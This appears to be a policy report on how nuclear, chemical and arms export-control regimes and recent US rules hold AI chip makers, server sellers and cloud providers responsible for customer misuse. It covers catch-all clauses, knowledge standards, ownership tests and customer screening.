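# Holding Chip and Cloud Suppliers Responsible for AI Misuse: Lessons from Nuclear, Chemical and Arms Export Controls

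## The suppliers of compute and the three export control regimes

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments first applied them to weapons and later to dual-use goods, which are civilian products that can also help make weapons, such as some pumps, lasers and industrial chemicals. Since October 2022 the United States has applied these controls broadly to advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. Companies that design, make, sell or rent out such chips are upstream suppliers. They provide computing power, or compute, and others decide how to use it. How much a government can reasonably demand of an upstream supplier depends on what the supplier knows about its customer and whether it can still act if the customer turns out to be misusing the compute.

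### From chip designer to final customer

Most AI chips are designed by companies that own no factories. Nvidia, the largest of these designers, knows how fast its chips are and therefore whether they exceed the limits in US export rules. It also knows its direct customers, but many of them are server makers, distributors and cloud companies that sell the chips, or access to them, to others. A designer can refuse an order, redesign a chip to fall under a limit, or withhold support from a buyer it distrusts, but it ordinarily cannot switch off a chip it has shipped.

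The chip factory, or foundry, works from the designer's files, and a separate packaging company often joins the finished silicon to its memory. A foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC can stop more than anyone else in the chain, since no chip exists until it makes one. But although it can measure the silicon, it has to rely on its client's word about who will use the chip, and the client may be a front. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that US rules deal with this by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without approved or authorised status is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption only by certain routes, and since November 2026 fewer routes are open, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

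Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then mount the chips in servers. They have the serial numbers and a delivery address, and sometimes a maintenance contract that sends their engineers to the site. Distributors, who buy servers and resell them, meet the purchaser, see the company's papers and the bank the money comes from, and can refuse the sale. But each further resale adds a buyer whom no company further up the chain has dealt with, and the chip designer may be four contracts away from the data center.

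The servers end up in a data centre, whose operator knows whose machines it houses and how much power they draw. If a cloud provider runs the servers, its customers rent time on the chips over the internet. The provider sees each customer's account and payments, how many chips they use, and for how long, but it generally does not look at the content of their work. Unlike a chip seller, it can cut off a customer's access immediately by closing the account. One firm may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips and rents them out from its own data centres.

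The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces these rules, now requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check their customers (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership from Macau or from Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

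### Two kinds of misuse

Compute is misused in two ways. Sometimes a barred buyer gets it, such as a foreign military that buys chips through a front company or rents them from a data centre in a third country. In other cases, a customer who is allowed to have the compute uses it to do harm, for instance to commit fraud or break into a hospital's network.

Whether a sale breaks a rule against supplying certain buyers depends on who the buyer is. In principle, that is already settled on the day of the sale, and a careful supplier might find it out. Supplying a barred buyer breaks the rule whether or not anyone observes harm. BIS justifies its newest controls by what such buyers could do with enough compute, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

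Checking a lawful customer at the time of sale may reveal nothing, since the customer may not yet have decided to do anything wrong. Only a supplier that keeps dealing with the customer has a chance of noticing if that changes. Export law often doesn't cover these cases, because nothing crosses a border when an American cloud provider rents American chips to an American company. Holding the provider responsible would then have to come through criminal law or lawsuits by the people harmed.

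Export control has also been about misuse by permitted buyers. Two of the three regimes (informal groups of supplier states that agree on common controls) were created because customers bought goods openly and then used them for weapons.

### Why governments founded the regimes

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium it had obtained with the help of a Canadian reactor and American heavy water (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025). Seven supplier states began meeting in London the following year, and by 1978 they had agreed on a list of nuclear material, equipment and technology that they would export only on conditions, the most important being safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iraq later bought dual-use items that were not on the list and diverted them to a secret weapons programme. In response, the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second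 list in 1992 for dual-use goods, including certain valves, pumps and lasers, which brought ordinary industrial firms under nuclear export control.

Iraq also prompted the creation of the Australia Group. In early 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and that at least some of the ingredients had come through legitimate trade. Several governments responded with controls on the chemicals, but the controls differed from country to country and buyers soon tried to get round them. Australia proposed a meeting to harmonize the controls. According to the group's history, 15 countries and the European Commission attended the meeting in Brussels in June 1985. The group has since extended its controls to biological agents and to equipment for making chemical and biological weapons.

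The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1996. Western states had used CoCom to restrict the flow of military and dual-use goods to the Eastern bloc during the Cold War, but Wassenaar does not target a particular group of adversaries. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* describes Wassenaar's purpose as preventing "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use goods, whoever the buyer. Wassenaar's dual-use list covers electronics, which makes it the natural place for any common rule on AI chips.

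| Regime | Began | What it controls | Participants | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material and equipment; related dual-use goods | 48 governments | Yes | Yes, since 2004 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapon ingredients, agents and production equipment | 42 countries and the EU | No | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms; dual-use goods and technologies | 42 states | Yes | No |

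China applied to join the Australia Group and Wassenaar in the 2000s, but both applications stalled because participants had doubts about its proliferation record. A fourth regime, the Missile Technology Control Regime, similarly covers missiles and drones that can carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### What binds a company

None of these bodies rests on a treaty. Participants in the Australia Group take on no legally binding obligations, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG FAQ* also describes its guidelines as not legally binding. Governments promise one another to write the common lists into their own law, and each decides its own licence applications. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no secretariat and does not check whether its participants apply the guidelines properly. However, a government that refuses to license a dual-use export tells the others, and they consult it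 before approving the same sale, to discourage buyers from shopping around.

A chip company therefore cannot break the rules of the Wassenaar Arrangement itself, only the laws of countries that have adopted them. Many non-participants copy the lists too, partly because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to have effective controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction. The share of trade affected is small. Reitmann reports that in the European Union in 2022, export controls covered 2 per cent of exports and governments refused 0.04 per cent.

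National laws turn the lists into duties in three ways. The first, list control, requires a licence because of what the item is. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists certain radiation shielding windows, for example, because weapons laboratories, as well as civilian plants, could use them. Before it lists a dual-use item, the group considers whether would-be bomb makers have sought it and whether control is feasible, which depends partly on the number of suppliers and the size of civilian demand. For advanced AI chips, the small number of suppliers would make control more feasible, but the enormous civilian demand would make it less so.

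An end-use control looks to the purpose. Since November 2026 an exporter needs a US licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. (The catch-all clause is an end-use control for goods that appear on no list.)

An end-user control depends on who receives the goods. The US Entity List names foreign companies and other parties to whom exporters may not send specified goods without a licence, even if a neighbouring firm could receive the same goods without one. In September 2025 BIS extended this and similar controls to affiliates of the listed companies, then suspended the extension that November. BIS's latest notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. A single shipment of chips can fall under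 all three controls, and the exporter must satisfy each one separately.

### Russia's veto and the American detour

The regimes decide by consensus, so one participant can stop a change to the lists. This has mattered a great deal in Wassenaar since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as both countries are members. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals for controls on quantum technologies. In 2023 the Netherlands, home of the chip equipment maker ASML, planned to propose controls on advanced chip-making machines, but Brockmann and Héau report that the Dutch trade minister thought consensus unlikely and a Russian block possible. Several more additions to the lists were blocked in 2025, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

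The lists are still being updated. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer have military significance. These are routine changes, and none of those the chair singled out concerns AI chips. But governments that had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in Wassenaar adopted them in national and EU law after the proposals failed there.

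Russia's veto only partly explains why controls on AI chips are mainly American. Wassenaar's lists apply to every destination alike, whereas the American chip controls targeted China. A SIPRI backgrounder dates the widening US restrictions on advanced semiconductors for China to 2018, well before the deadlock, and notes that under President Biden they often went beyond the regimes' lists. Even without Russia, it would have been awkward to agree such controls in a body that had given up targeting particular adversaries. Washington has since lost some interest in seeking agreement there, and in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

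The United States can act alone because its foreign direct product rule extends US law to chips made abroad with American technology. Suppose a company in one Asian country designs a chip, a foundry in a second makes it, and a data centre in a third buys it. Even though the chip never enters the United States, US law treats it as an American item if it exceeds the performance limits and the foundry made it with certain American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them. Whether the seller then needs a BIS licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use, as it would for a chip exported from California. Since leading foundries all depend on American tools or design software, the rule covers nearly all advanced AI chips. The version of the rule for these chips applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide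 reach in November 2026 while scrapping most of the regulation that had introduced it.

An export control regime depends on agreement among the governments that enforce its lists. The foreign direct product rule does not depend on such agreement, so BIS has to find other ways to get foreign governments to help enforce it. BIS has said it will consider import restrictions and new licence requirements on advanced chips for countries that tolerate evasion of its newest rule.

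BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment for China in October 2022. A year later it based the performance test on total processing performance, a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It never did, but for eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded it. The same rule tightened the presumption for foundries and required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,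 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exemption for companies with American headquarters or parents. It also introduced the control on data centres that rent compute to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

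## Catch-all clauses: when a supplier is held to have known

The control on data centres that BIS introduced in November 2026 applies only if the seller knows how its customer will use the chips. This kind of condition comes from the catch-all clauses that governments wrote into export law after Iraq had bought unlisted goods for its weapons programmes. A company can comply with a control list by measuring its own product, but to comply with a catch-all clause it has to learn what someone else intends to do with the product. The clauses differ in how much the company must know before it has any obligation to its government.

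### What the three regimes agreed

The Australia Group adopted its catch-all clause in 2002. Under the version in its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods if a government tells it that they may be meant for chemical or biological weapons activities. An exporter that is itself aware that the goods are meant for such activities must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The government can therefore act on a possibility, but the exporter has to report only what it is aware of. Under this text, suspicion alone does not oblige an exporter to notify anyone.

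Wassenaar's participants adopted almost the same wording for military uses in 2003, and it appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018). Again the exporter needs a licence if the government tells it of a possible military use, and must notify the government if it is aware of one. But the clause covers only destinations under a binding United Nations arms embargo or a regional embargo that the exporting state observes. An unlisted diesel engine bound for a tank factory falls under the clause if the factory is in an embargoed country, but may not if it is in a neighbouring one. Each government also writes its own definition of "military end-use", though the suggested definition is use together with an item on the national list of military goods.

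The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 2004 with a shorter text, which the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) reproduces. Under this text, governments should require a licence for unlisted goods that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity. The clause has no condition about what the exporter knows. Read literally, it would require the seller of an ordinary pump to apply for a licence whenever the pump was meant for a bomb, even if nobody had told the seller. The guidelines leave the details to each country's licensing practice, so national law has to supply the knowledge test.

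The nuclear clause is also narrower than the group's rule for listed goods. Under that rule, governments should refuse to license goods for weapons work or for "unsafeguarded" fuel-cycle work, such as an enrichment plant that international inspectors cannot visit. The catch-all clause covers only explosive activity, which includes research, design, manufacture and testing of a device or its components. It therefore covers a supplier of unlisted parts to a secret enrichment plant only if somebody can connect the plant to a bomb.

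Governments coordinate less over catch-all refusals than over refusals to export listed goods. Australia Group participants normally consult one another before approving a sale that another participant has refused, but this rule doesn't cover catch-all refusals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group only encourages its participants to share information about such refusals, while Wassenaar's participants have agreed to exchange it. A company that loses a sale under its own country's catch-all clause may see a foreign competitor make the sale without the two governments discussing it.

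### How European law applies them

The European Union (2021) put these commitments into Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, which binds exporters in every member state. The article covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that can carry them, military uses in embargoed countries, and parts for military goods exported illegally from a member state. It keeps the rule that an exporter who has been told of such a use needs a licence, while one who is aware of it must notify the authorities. The EU's procedures for examining other states' licence refusals also cover unlisted goods, unlike the Australia Group's.

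Article 4 is poorly suited to computing power. Its definition of military end-use covers building goods into a listed military item, using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such an item, and using unfinished products in a plant that makes them. Servers that a weapons laboratory uses to design a missile might count as analytical equipment, but servers that an army uses to sift intercepted phone calls probably would not. The definition of an arms embargo is also narrow, requiring a decision or common position of the EU Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding Security Council resolution. The EU's embargo on China dates from a political declaration by heads of government in 1989, so it is doubtful whether the military clause applies to China at all.

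Article 5 adds a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance goods meant for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. It applies only to goods specially designed for covert surveillance, so it does not cover a general-purpose AI server, even if a secret police force runs face recognition on it.

Member states may go further than these common rules and require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspecting a forbidden use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 states do so, as do the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia. The other 11 states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, do not. A Swedish exporter may therefore need a licence when a German exporter with the same order and the same suspicions does not.

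The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) listed only seven states, plus part of Belgium, as having the suspicion trigger. Some of the increase since then is real, because Ireland's provision took effect in August 2024. But Italy's has been in force since February 2018 and the 2022 table still listed Italy as a "no", so part of the increase may be due to late reporting. The Netherlands changed from "yes" to "no".

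These tables count laws, but it is harder to establish how often authorities use them. Article 4 lets a government withhold the details of a case from other member states if it considers them too sensitive, and according to the regulation's preamble, annual reports must protect confidential licensing data. Refusals are probably few, since EU governments refuse very few exports of any kind. That would prove little about the clauses' effect, because if a clause persuades exporters to drop doubtful customers, they never apply for licences that could be refused.

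### Knowledge in American law

The US regulations collected in BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy* prohibit unlicensed exports to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities, and restrict what Americans may do to support such activities. An exporter that knows of a forbidden use must get a licence or drop the sale. The licence requirement already exists, with no separate notification step, and the exporter has to judge for itself whether what it knows amounts to "knowledge". In Europe, the authority decides whether an exporter's awareness leads to a licence requirement.

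The definition of "knowledge" in the Export Administration Regulations dates from 1996. It covers positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, as well as "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer such awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. Phrases such as "reason to know" have the same meaning throughout the regulations.

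NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) compares this with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. NYU Compliance & Enforcement explains elsewhere that the act has used the high-probability standard since 1988, largely to deal with companies that pay bribes through agents. A company that pays an agent an enormous commission has reason to wonder where the money goes, just as a server maker has reason to wonder where its servers go when a distributor will not name the final customer.

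For years BIS made little use of the second half of the definition. That changed with guidance in July and October 2024 and May 2025, followed by a $5.8 million settlement in August 2025. Another settlement later that year was based on what the exporter had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, which NYU Compliance & Enforcement calls an escalation.

BIS can also make a supplier's knowledge irrelevant by sending what exporters call an "is informed" letter. Under the rule on military intelligence, for example, BIS may notify a company individually, or everyone through the Federal Register, that specific exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The rule covers any item under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary. Nvidia told investors in August 2022 that the government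 had ordered it to get licences for A100 and H100 chips going to China and Russia, about six weeks before BIS published its first broad chip controls.

A letter lets the government act on intelligence it would rather not share, and the company cannot then dispute what it knew. But a letter works only if officials learn of the sale in time. Sellers file no application for goods that need no licence, so the government often depends on them to notice the problem.

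| Text | What sets it off | Uses covered | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Government tells the exporter, or the exporter is aware | Chemical and biological weapons | If told, get a licence; if aware, notify the authorities |
| Wassenaar | Government tells the exporter, or the exporter is aware | Military use in countries under an arms embargo | If told, get a licence; if aware, notify the authorities |
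| Nuclear Suppliers Group | The goods are or may be meant for a forbidden use | Nuclear explosive devices | Get a licence, on terms each country sets |
| EU, Article 4 | Government tells the exporter, or the exporter is aware; in some states, grounds for suspicion | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; missiles; military use under embargo; parts for illegally exported arms | If told or (where the law says so) suspicious, get a licence; if aware, notify the authorities |
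| US, Part 744 | Government tells the exporter, or the exporter has "knowledge", including awareness of a high probability | Weapons of mass destruction; military intelligence in named countries; since November 2026, large-scale compute for companies from China and other embargoed countries | Get a licence or drop the sale |

### The May 2025 guidance on training AI models

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it left a gap. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them from a data centre in a third country. BIS had no rule on such rentals, so it turned to its existing end-use controls. The BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reasons that access to these chips for training AI models could help military intelligence and weapons programmes in Country Group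 D:5, and that the catch-all controls may therefore apply. (BIS calls them catch-all controls although the chips are listed, because they can require a licence where the list does not.)

The statement describes three kinds of activity. In the first, a seller ships chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. In the second, a provider that already has the chips changes their use or user, knowing that they will be used for such training. This can require a licence even if the chips never cross a border. In the third, an American company or individual provides a service or works under a contract, knowing that the work may assist such training. An engineer who helps set up the cluster could fall under this third category.

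In each case the person must know more than the customer's nationality. BIS states that a licence requirement may arise from knowledge that the model "will be used" for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) reads the test more broadly, as knowledge that the model "may serve" those purposes. The difference matters a great deal for general-purpose models, because almost any of them may serve an intelligence agency. Under the narrower reading, a provider would need evidence of a particular customer's plans, which few customers would disclose.

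The answer lies between the two readings, because a high probability is enough to meet the definition of knowledge. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement* accordingly treats the statement as a warning to foreign data centres with Chinese clients. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* goes further, arguing that the statement itself puts cloud providers on notice, which may allow BIS to impute knowledge to them in some cases. But a general warning that some Chinese customers train models for the military does not make it highly probable that a given customer does.

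BIS also warned that it might put foreign firms on the Entity List for training such models even if they had broken no rule. Arnold & Porter points out that this threatens firms without the required knowledge, and even firms whose work has no other connection to US export law. For a cloud provider that rents out American chips, losing access to them because of a listing could be worse than a fine.

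The statement covers only training, which it defines as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimisation algorithms improve it, and does not mention running a finished model for users. The November 2026 rule drops that distinction and, more importantly, changes what the seller has to know. As Morrison Foerster explains, a licence is necessary when the seller knows at the time of the transaction that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. Apart from an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, the customer's purpose no longer matters. The seller has to find out how much compute the customers will rent and who their parent companies are. Both are difficult to establish, but a seller can check them against documents, unlike an intention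 to build weapons.

### An order for 2,000 servers

Suppose a four-month-old company with no website orders 2,000 AI servers worth several hundred million dollars. It wants them delivered to a country for which neither the seller's government nor the United States requires a licence based on destination. Each server has eight chips rated at about 16,000 TPP, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100.

Under the Australia Group and Wassenaar texts, the seller has no duty yet, because no government has told it anything and a missing website does not make it aware of a weapons programme. If the destination country is under no embargo, Wassenaar's clause would not apply anyway, even if the buyer is a front for another country's army, unless the seller learns that the servers will be sent on. The nuclear clause would apply if the buyer wanted the servers to design warheads, but the seller has no way of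 knowing that.

The answer under EU law depends on the country. Nothing in the order makes a German seller "aware" of a forbidden use, so it can ship. A Swedish seller must ask whether it has grounds for suspicion. The order is odd, but the Swedish rule concerns suspicion that the goods are meant for one of the uses in Article 4, and the buyer might equally be a property speculator, a tax evader or a start-up in a hurry. On these facts the Swedish seller could argue that it has no duty, though it would be wise to call the licensing office. Wassenaar's advisory questions for industry treat a buyer that is hard to trace as a reason for closer scrutiny, and suggest contacting the authorities in case of doubt.

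An American seller, or a foreign one selling chips under US jurisdiction, has to inquire earlier, when the order arrives and before there is any suspicion of weapons. The missing website is a red flag, which obliges the seller to ask more questions before it ships. The size of the order is another reason for care. At about 10 kilowatts each, the servers would draw 20 megawatts. The client alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* describes BIS's advice of May 2025 that sellers should look more closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of such equipment. The seller must also make the ownership checks that BIS introduced in November 2026.

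Whether the seller needs a licence depends on what it learns from its inquiry. Suppose the buyer explains that it will rent a tenth of the servers to a games company whose parent is in Shenzhen. That answer would not have triggered the licence requirement under the May 2025 statement, since nothing connects the games company to weapons or military intelligence. It does under the November 2026 rule. Each server counts for 128,000 TPP, so 94 of them exceed the threshold, and the games company would have 200. The seller needs a licence for the sale even if the games company only ever trains computer opponents for its games. Spreading the servers over several sites would not remove the requirement if the sites are networked to work as one.

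If the buyer truthfully says that all its tenants are local, the seller may ship. If the buyer takes on a large Chinese tenant a year later, the seller has not broken the rule, because the test is what the seller knew at the time of the sale. The new use is a transfer that needs a licence, and whoever has the servers at that point must get it.

The seller is in the most awkward position if the buyer refuses to answer. If it ships without knowing of any Chinese tenant and one turns up, BIS can cite the unanswered questions as evidence that the seller avoided learning the facts. If an "is informed" letter arrives while the seller is still deciding, it needs a licence whatever the buyer has told it.

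### Does a knowledge test reward not asking?

A rule that ties duties to knowledge seems to give a seller a reason to stay ignorant. A careful exporter pays for a report on its customer's owners, finds a parent company in China and loses the sale, while a competitor that commissions no report ships the order.

The European wording is open to this objection. Article 4 requires an exporter to notify the authorities when it "is aware" of a forbidden use, but does not mention exporters that avoid finding out. For cyber-surveillance goods, Article 5 refers to an exporter that is aware "according to its due diligence findings". This can be read as requiring due diligence, but neither article itself orders exporters to investigate, so an exporter that has not done so may have no findings to make it aware.

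The American reply is that the law already counts wilful blindness as knowledge. BIS's May 2025 statement forbids companies to "self-blind" to avoid licence requirements. Once a warning sign has appeared, deliberately ignoring it is itself evidence against the seller. In the example above, the American seller would be worse off if it had not asked about the missing website than if it had asked and received a false but convincing answer.

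This covers deliberate ignorance but not all ignorance, because a seller can wilfully avoid a fact only if it already has some inkling of it. A company that sells only through distributors, and never deals with the final customers, may receive very few warning signs and so have nothing to disregard. Such a company may be honest and may have chosen distributors for ordinary commercial reasons.

In 2004 BIS proposed narrowing this gap by adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of knowledge and replacing the words "high probability". A company could then have been liable for missing what a sensible exporter would have noticed. The objection to such a standard is that it treats inexperienced exporters the same as evasive ones. The definition still contains the words "high probability", so BIS did not adopt the proposal.

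BIS has since told sellers to investigate. The data-centre control still depends on knowledge, however, so it is unclear what a seller has violated if it checks nothing and its customer turns out to have no Chinese tenants, since no licence was needed. If the customer does have Chinese tenants, the missing checks will count heavily against the seller. BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster considers these claims contestable.

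It can also be unclear what a company knows. Export Law Blog discusses a case in which BIS charged a manufacturer, Amplifier Research, with acting with knowledge of illegal exports. It observes that the definition of knowledge does not settle when a company, as opposed to an employee, knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. This could decide a case against a large server maker. A salesman may hear that the buyer's money comes from Shenzhen, while an installation engineer hears that the buyer has set aside forty racks for a foreign tenant. If the two never speak, the company's employees have all the necessary information between them, but none of them has connected it.

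## Screening customers before a sale

Customer screening, which companies also call know-your-customer checks, gives one office everything a supplier's staff know about a customer before the goods leave. This avoids the problem of a salesman and an engineer who never compare notes. The seller first establishes who the buyer is and who owns it, then gets a written statement of what the goods are for. If anything still looks wrong, the seller has to clear up the doubt or else refuse the order, apply for a licence or report the enquiry. The export control regimes' good-practice texts recommend much the same steps for pumps and chemicals as BIS now requires or advises for AI chips. But a chip seller learns less from a buyer's stated purpose than a pump maker does, and American chip rules have come to depend heavily on who owns the buyer instead.

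### Who the buyer is

The cheapest check is to compare names with government lists. The US government merges its lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List, into one Consolidated Screening List, and software can check a customer and its freight company against it in seconds. A Chinese, Arabic or Russian name may have several English spellings, so a strict search misses some listed parties, while a loose one flags many innocent people. Screening also misses companies newly set up to buy servers, because they are not yet on any list.

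The seller also has to check that the buyer is a real business, by reading the company register, calling the number on its letterhead or visiting. In its May 2025 advice to chip sellers, BIS suggested looking at the date of incorporation, and listed as a warning sign that a customer had bought no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022. This sign is weak on its own because the generative AI boom started within weeks of the controls, so an honest start-up that set out to build data centres in 2023 looks much like a front company on paper.

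### Who owns it

Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the buyer is located. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia counts as Chinese for this purpose, even if it employs only Malaysians.

For a year, sellers were unsure whether this headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for those chips from an end-user control into its new worldwide licence requirement. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule, but did not explain what happened to the older test inside it. On 31 May 2026, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which confirms that the test had applied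 all along because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. News reports such as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead describe an opening that the Commerce Department itself had created. NTD adds that it is unclear how many chips went through it.

Both accounts have some merit. BIS had never announced that Chinese subsidiaries abroad could buy freely, and a careful seller would have asked. But BIS had also said that it would not enforce the paragraph containing the test for most destinations. The guidance refers exporters to the voluntary self-disclosure procedure, which suggests that BIS may regard some of that year's sales as violations. It does let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already have, until further notice.

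To apply the test, a seller must trace a chain of shareholders up to the top company. Companies are making this harder, often for ordinary commercial reasons. Shu (2026), in *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label*, describes a growing number of Chinese technology and semiconductor companies that set up an entity in Singapore and manufacture in Malaysia to loosen their association with China. If the parent company is still in Shenzhen, the test covers the Singapore entity. If the founders move the head office itself to Singapore and hold the shares personally, the result depends on what counts as a headquarters, which the May 2026 guidance does not define.

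The ownership checks that BIS introduced in November 2026 address part of this problem, but the licence requirement still depends on the location of the headquarters. A seller who finds that a Chinese investor holds 30 per cent of a Norwegian data centre company does not need a licence for that reason alone, but has reason to ask further questions.

The suspended 50% affiliates rule depends on who owns a company, not where its head office is. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), if companies on the Entity List together own at least half of another company, directly or indirectly, the list's restrictions automatically apply to that company. If two listed companies own 30 and 25 per cent of a distributor, for example, the rule restricts the distributor because their combined stake is 55 per cent. If the distributor owns half of a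 data centre company, the rule restricts the data centre company too, although the listed companies' combined stake in it, multiplied down the chain, is only 27.5 per cent.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS stayed it on 10 November 2025. The restrictions were due to return automatically a year later, but the day before, BIS extended the stay to 10 January 2027. Unless BIS acts again, sellers will then have to know who holds even fairly small stakes in every customer that receives controlled American goods, because those stakes add up.

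BIS estimated that the one-year stay would save exporters 245 licence applications, a small number for a rule that covers unlisted subsidiaries worldwide. Many sellers would probably drop these subsidiaries as customers rather than apply, and the estimate excludes those lost sales.

The stay matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods. The headquarters test covers an overseas subsidiary of Huawei, which is on the Entity List, whether or not the affiliates rule is in force. The stay mainly helps such subsidiaries buy less advanced components, and it helps affiliates of listed companies whose parents are outside the D:5 countries.

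### What the goods are for, and what the buyer will sign

A pump maker can learn a lot about a customer's purpose from an order. An engineer who knows the trade will notice if a food-packaging factory orders pumps that resist corrosion by uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. An order for AI servers reveals less, because the same eight-chip server can be used to design medicines or missiles. The seller can check only whether the quantity and the site are plausible. BIS's May 2025 advice therefore includes warning signs about the data centre, such as a customer that cannot show it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the equipment, or that gives a private home as the delivery address.

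The seller then asks for an end-user statement, a signed document in which the final customer says what it will do with the goods. Wassenaar's participants have published a list of the assurances that governments commonly ask for. The list includes the names of all parties to the transaction, a description of the goods and their use, a promise not to use them in weapons of mass destruction, and a promise not to re-export them without approval. Some governments also ask the customer to accept on-site inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines extend these promises to any "replica" of the goods, since a buyer with a good machine shop could copy a pump.

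The statement is useful even though a customer that intends to lie will sign it, because it records what the customer claimed on a particular date. If the servers later turn up somewhere else, the seller can show what it was told, and the customer cannot claim a misunderstanding. A vague statement can also be a warning sign, since a genuine operator knows the address of its data centre.

For advanced chips going to China, BIS has turned the end-user statement into something much longer. Until January 2026 it reviewed applications for such exports with a presumption of denial. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of total memory bandwidth, limits that Nvidia's H200 meets. In return the exporter must certify several things about its customer:

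- The customer and its remote users are not military, military-intelligence or weapons users, and no listed party will get remote access.
- The customer has procedures for screening its own users, which the exporter must describe to BIS.
- The exporter has a list of any intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.
- A customer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's authorisation.
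- The customer's site has physical security, which the exporter must also describe.

The exporter thus vouches for screening that its customer will do later, on users the exporter will never meet. BIS plans to verify relevant certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but an exporter in California has few ways to check for itself who logs in to a data centre in Guizhou.

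Other conditions are easier to verify. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no stake in any party to the deal, must test a sample from each shipment in the United States and confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay chips for American customers, and that exports of a model to China and Macau will not exceed half the computing power of that model already shipped to American customers. A designer that has shipped 100,000 units of a model at home could send at most 50,000. These supply conditions limit how much compute China gets and protect American buyers, but they do not help establish whether a particular Chinese customer is harmless.

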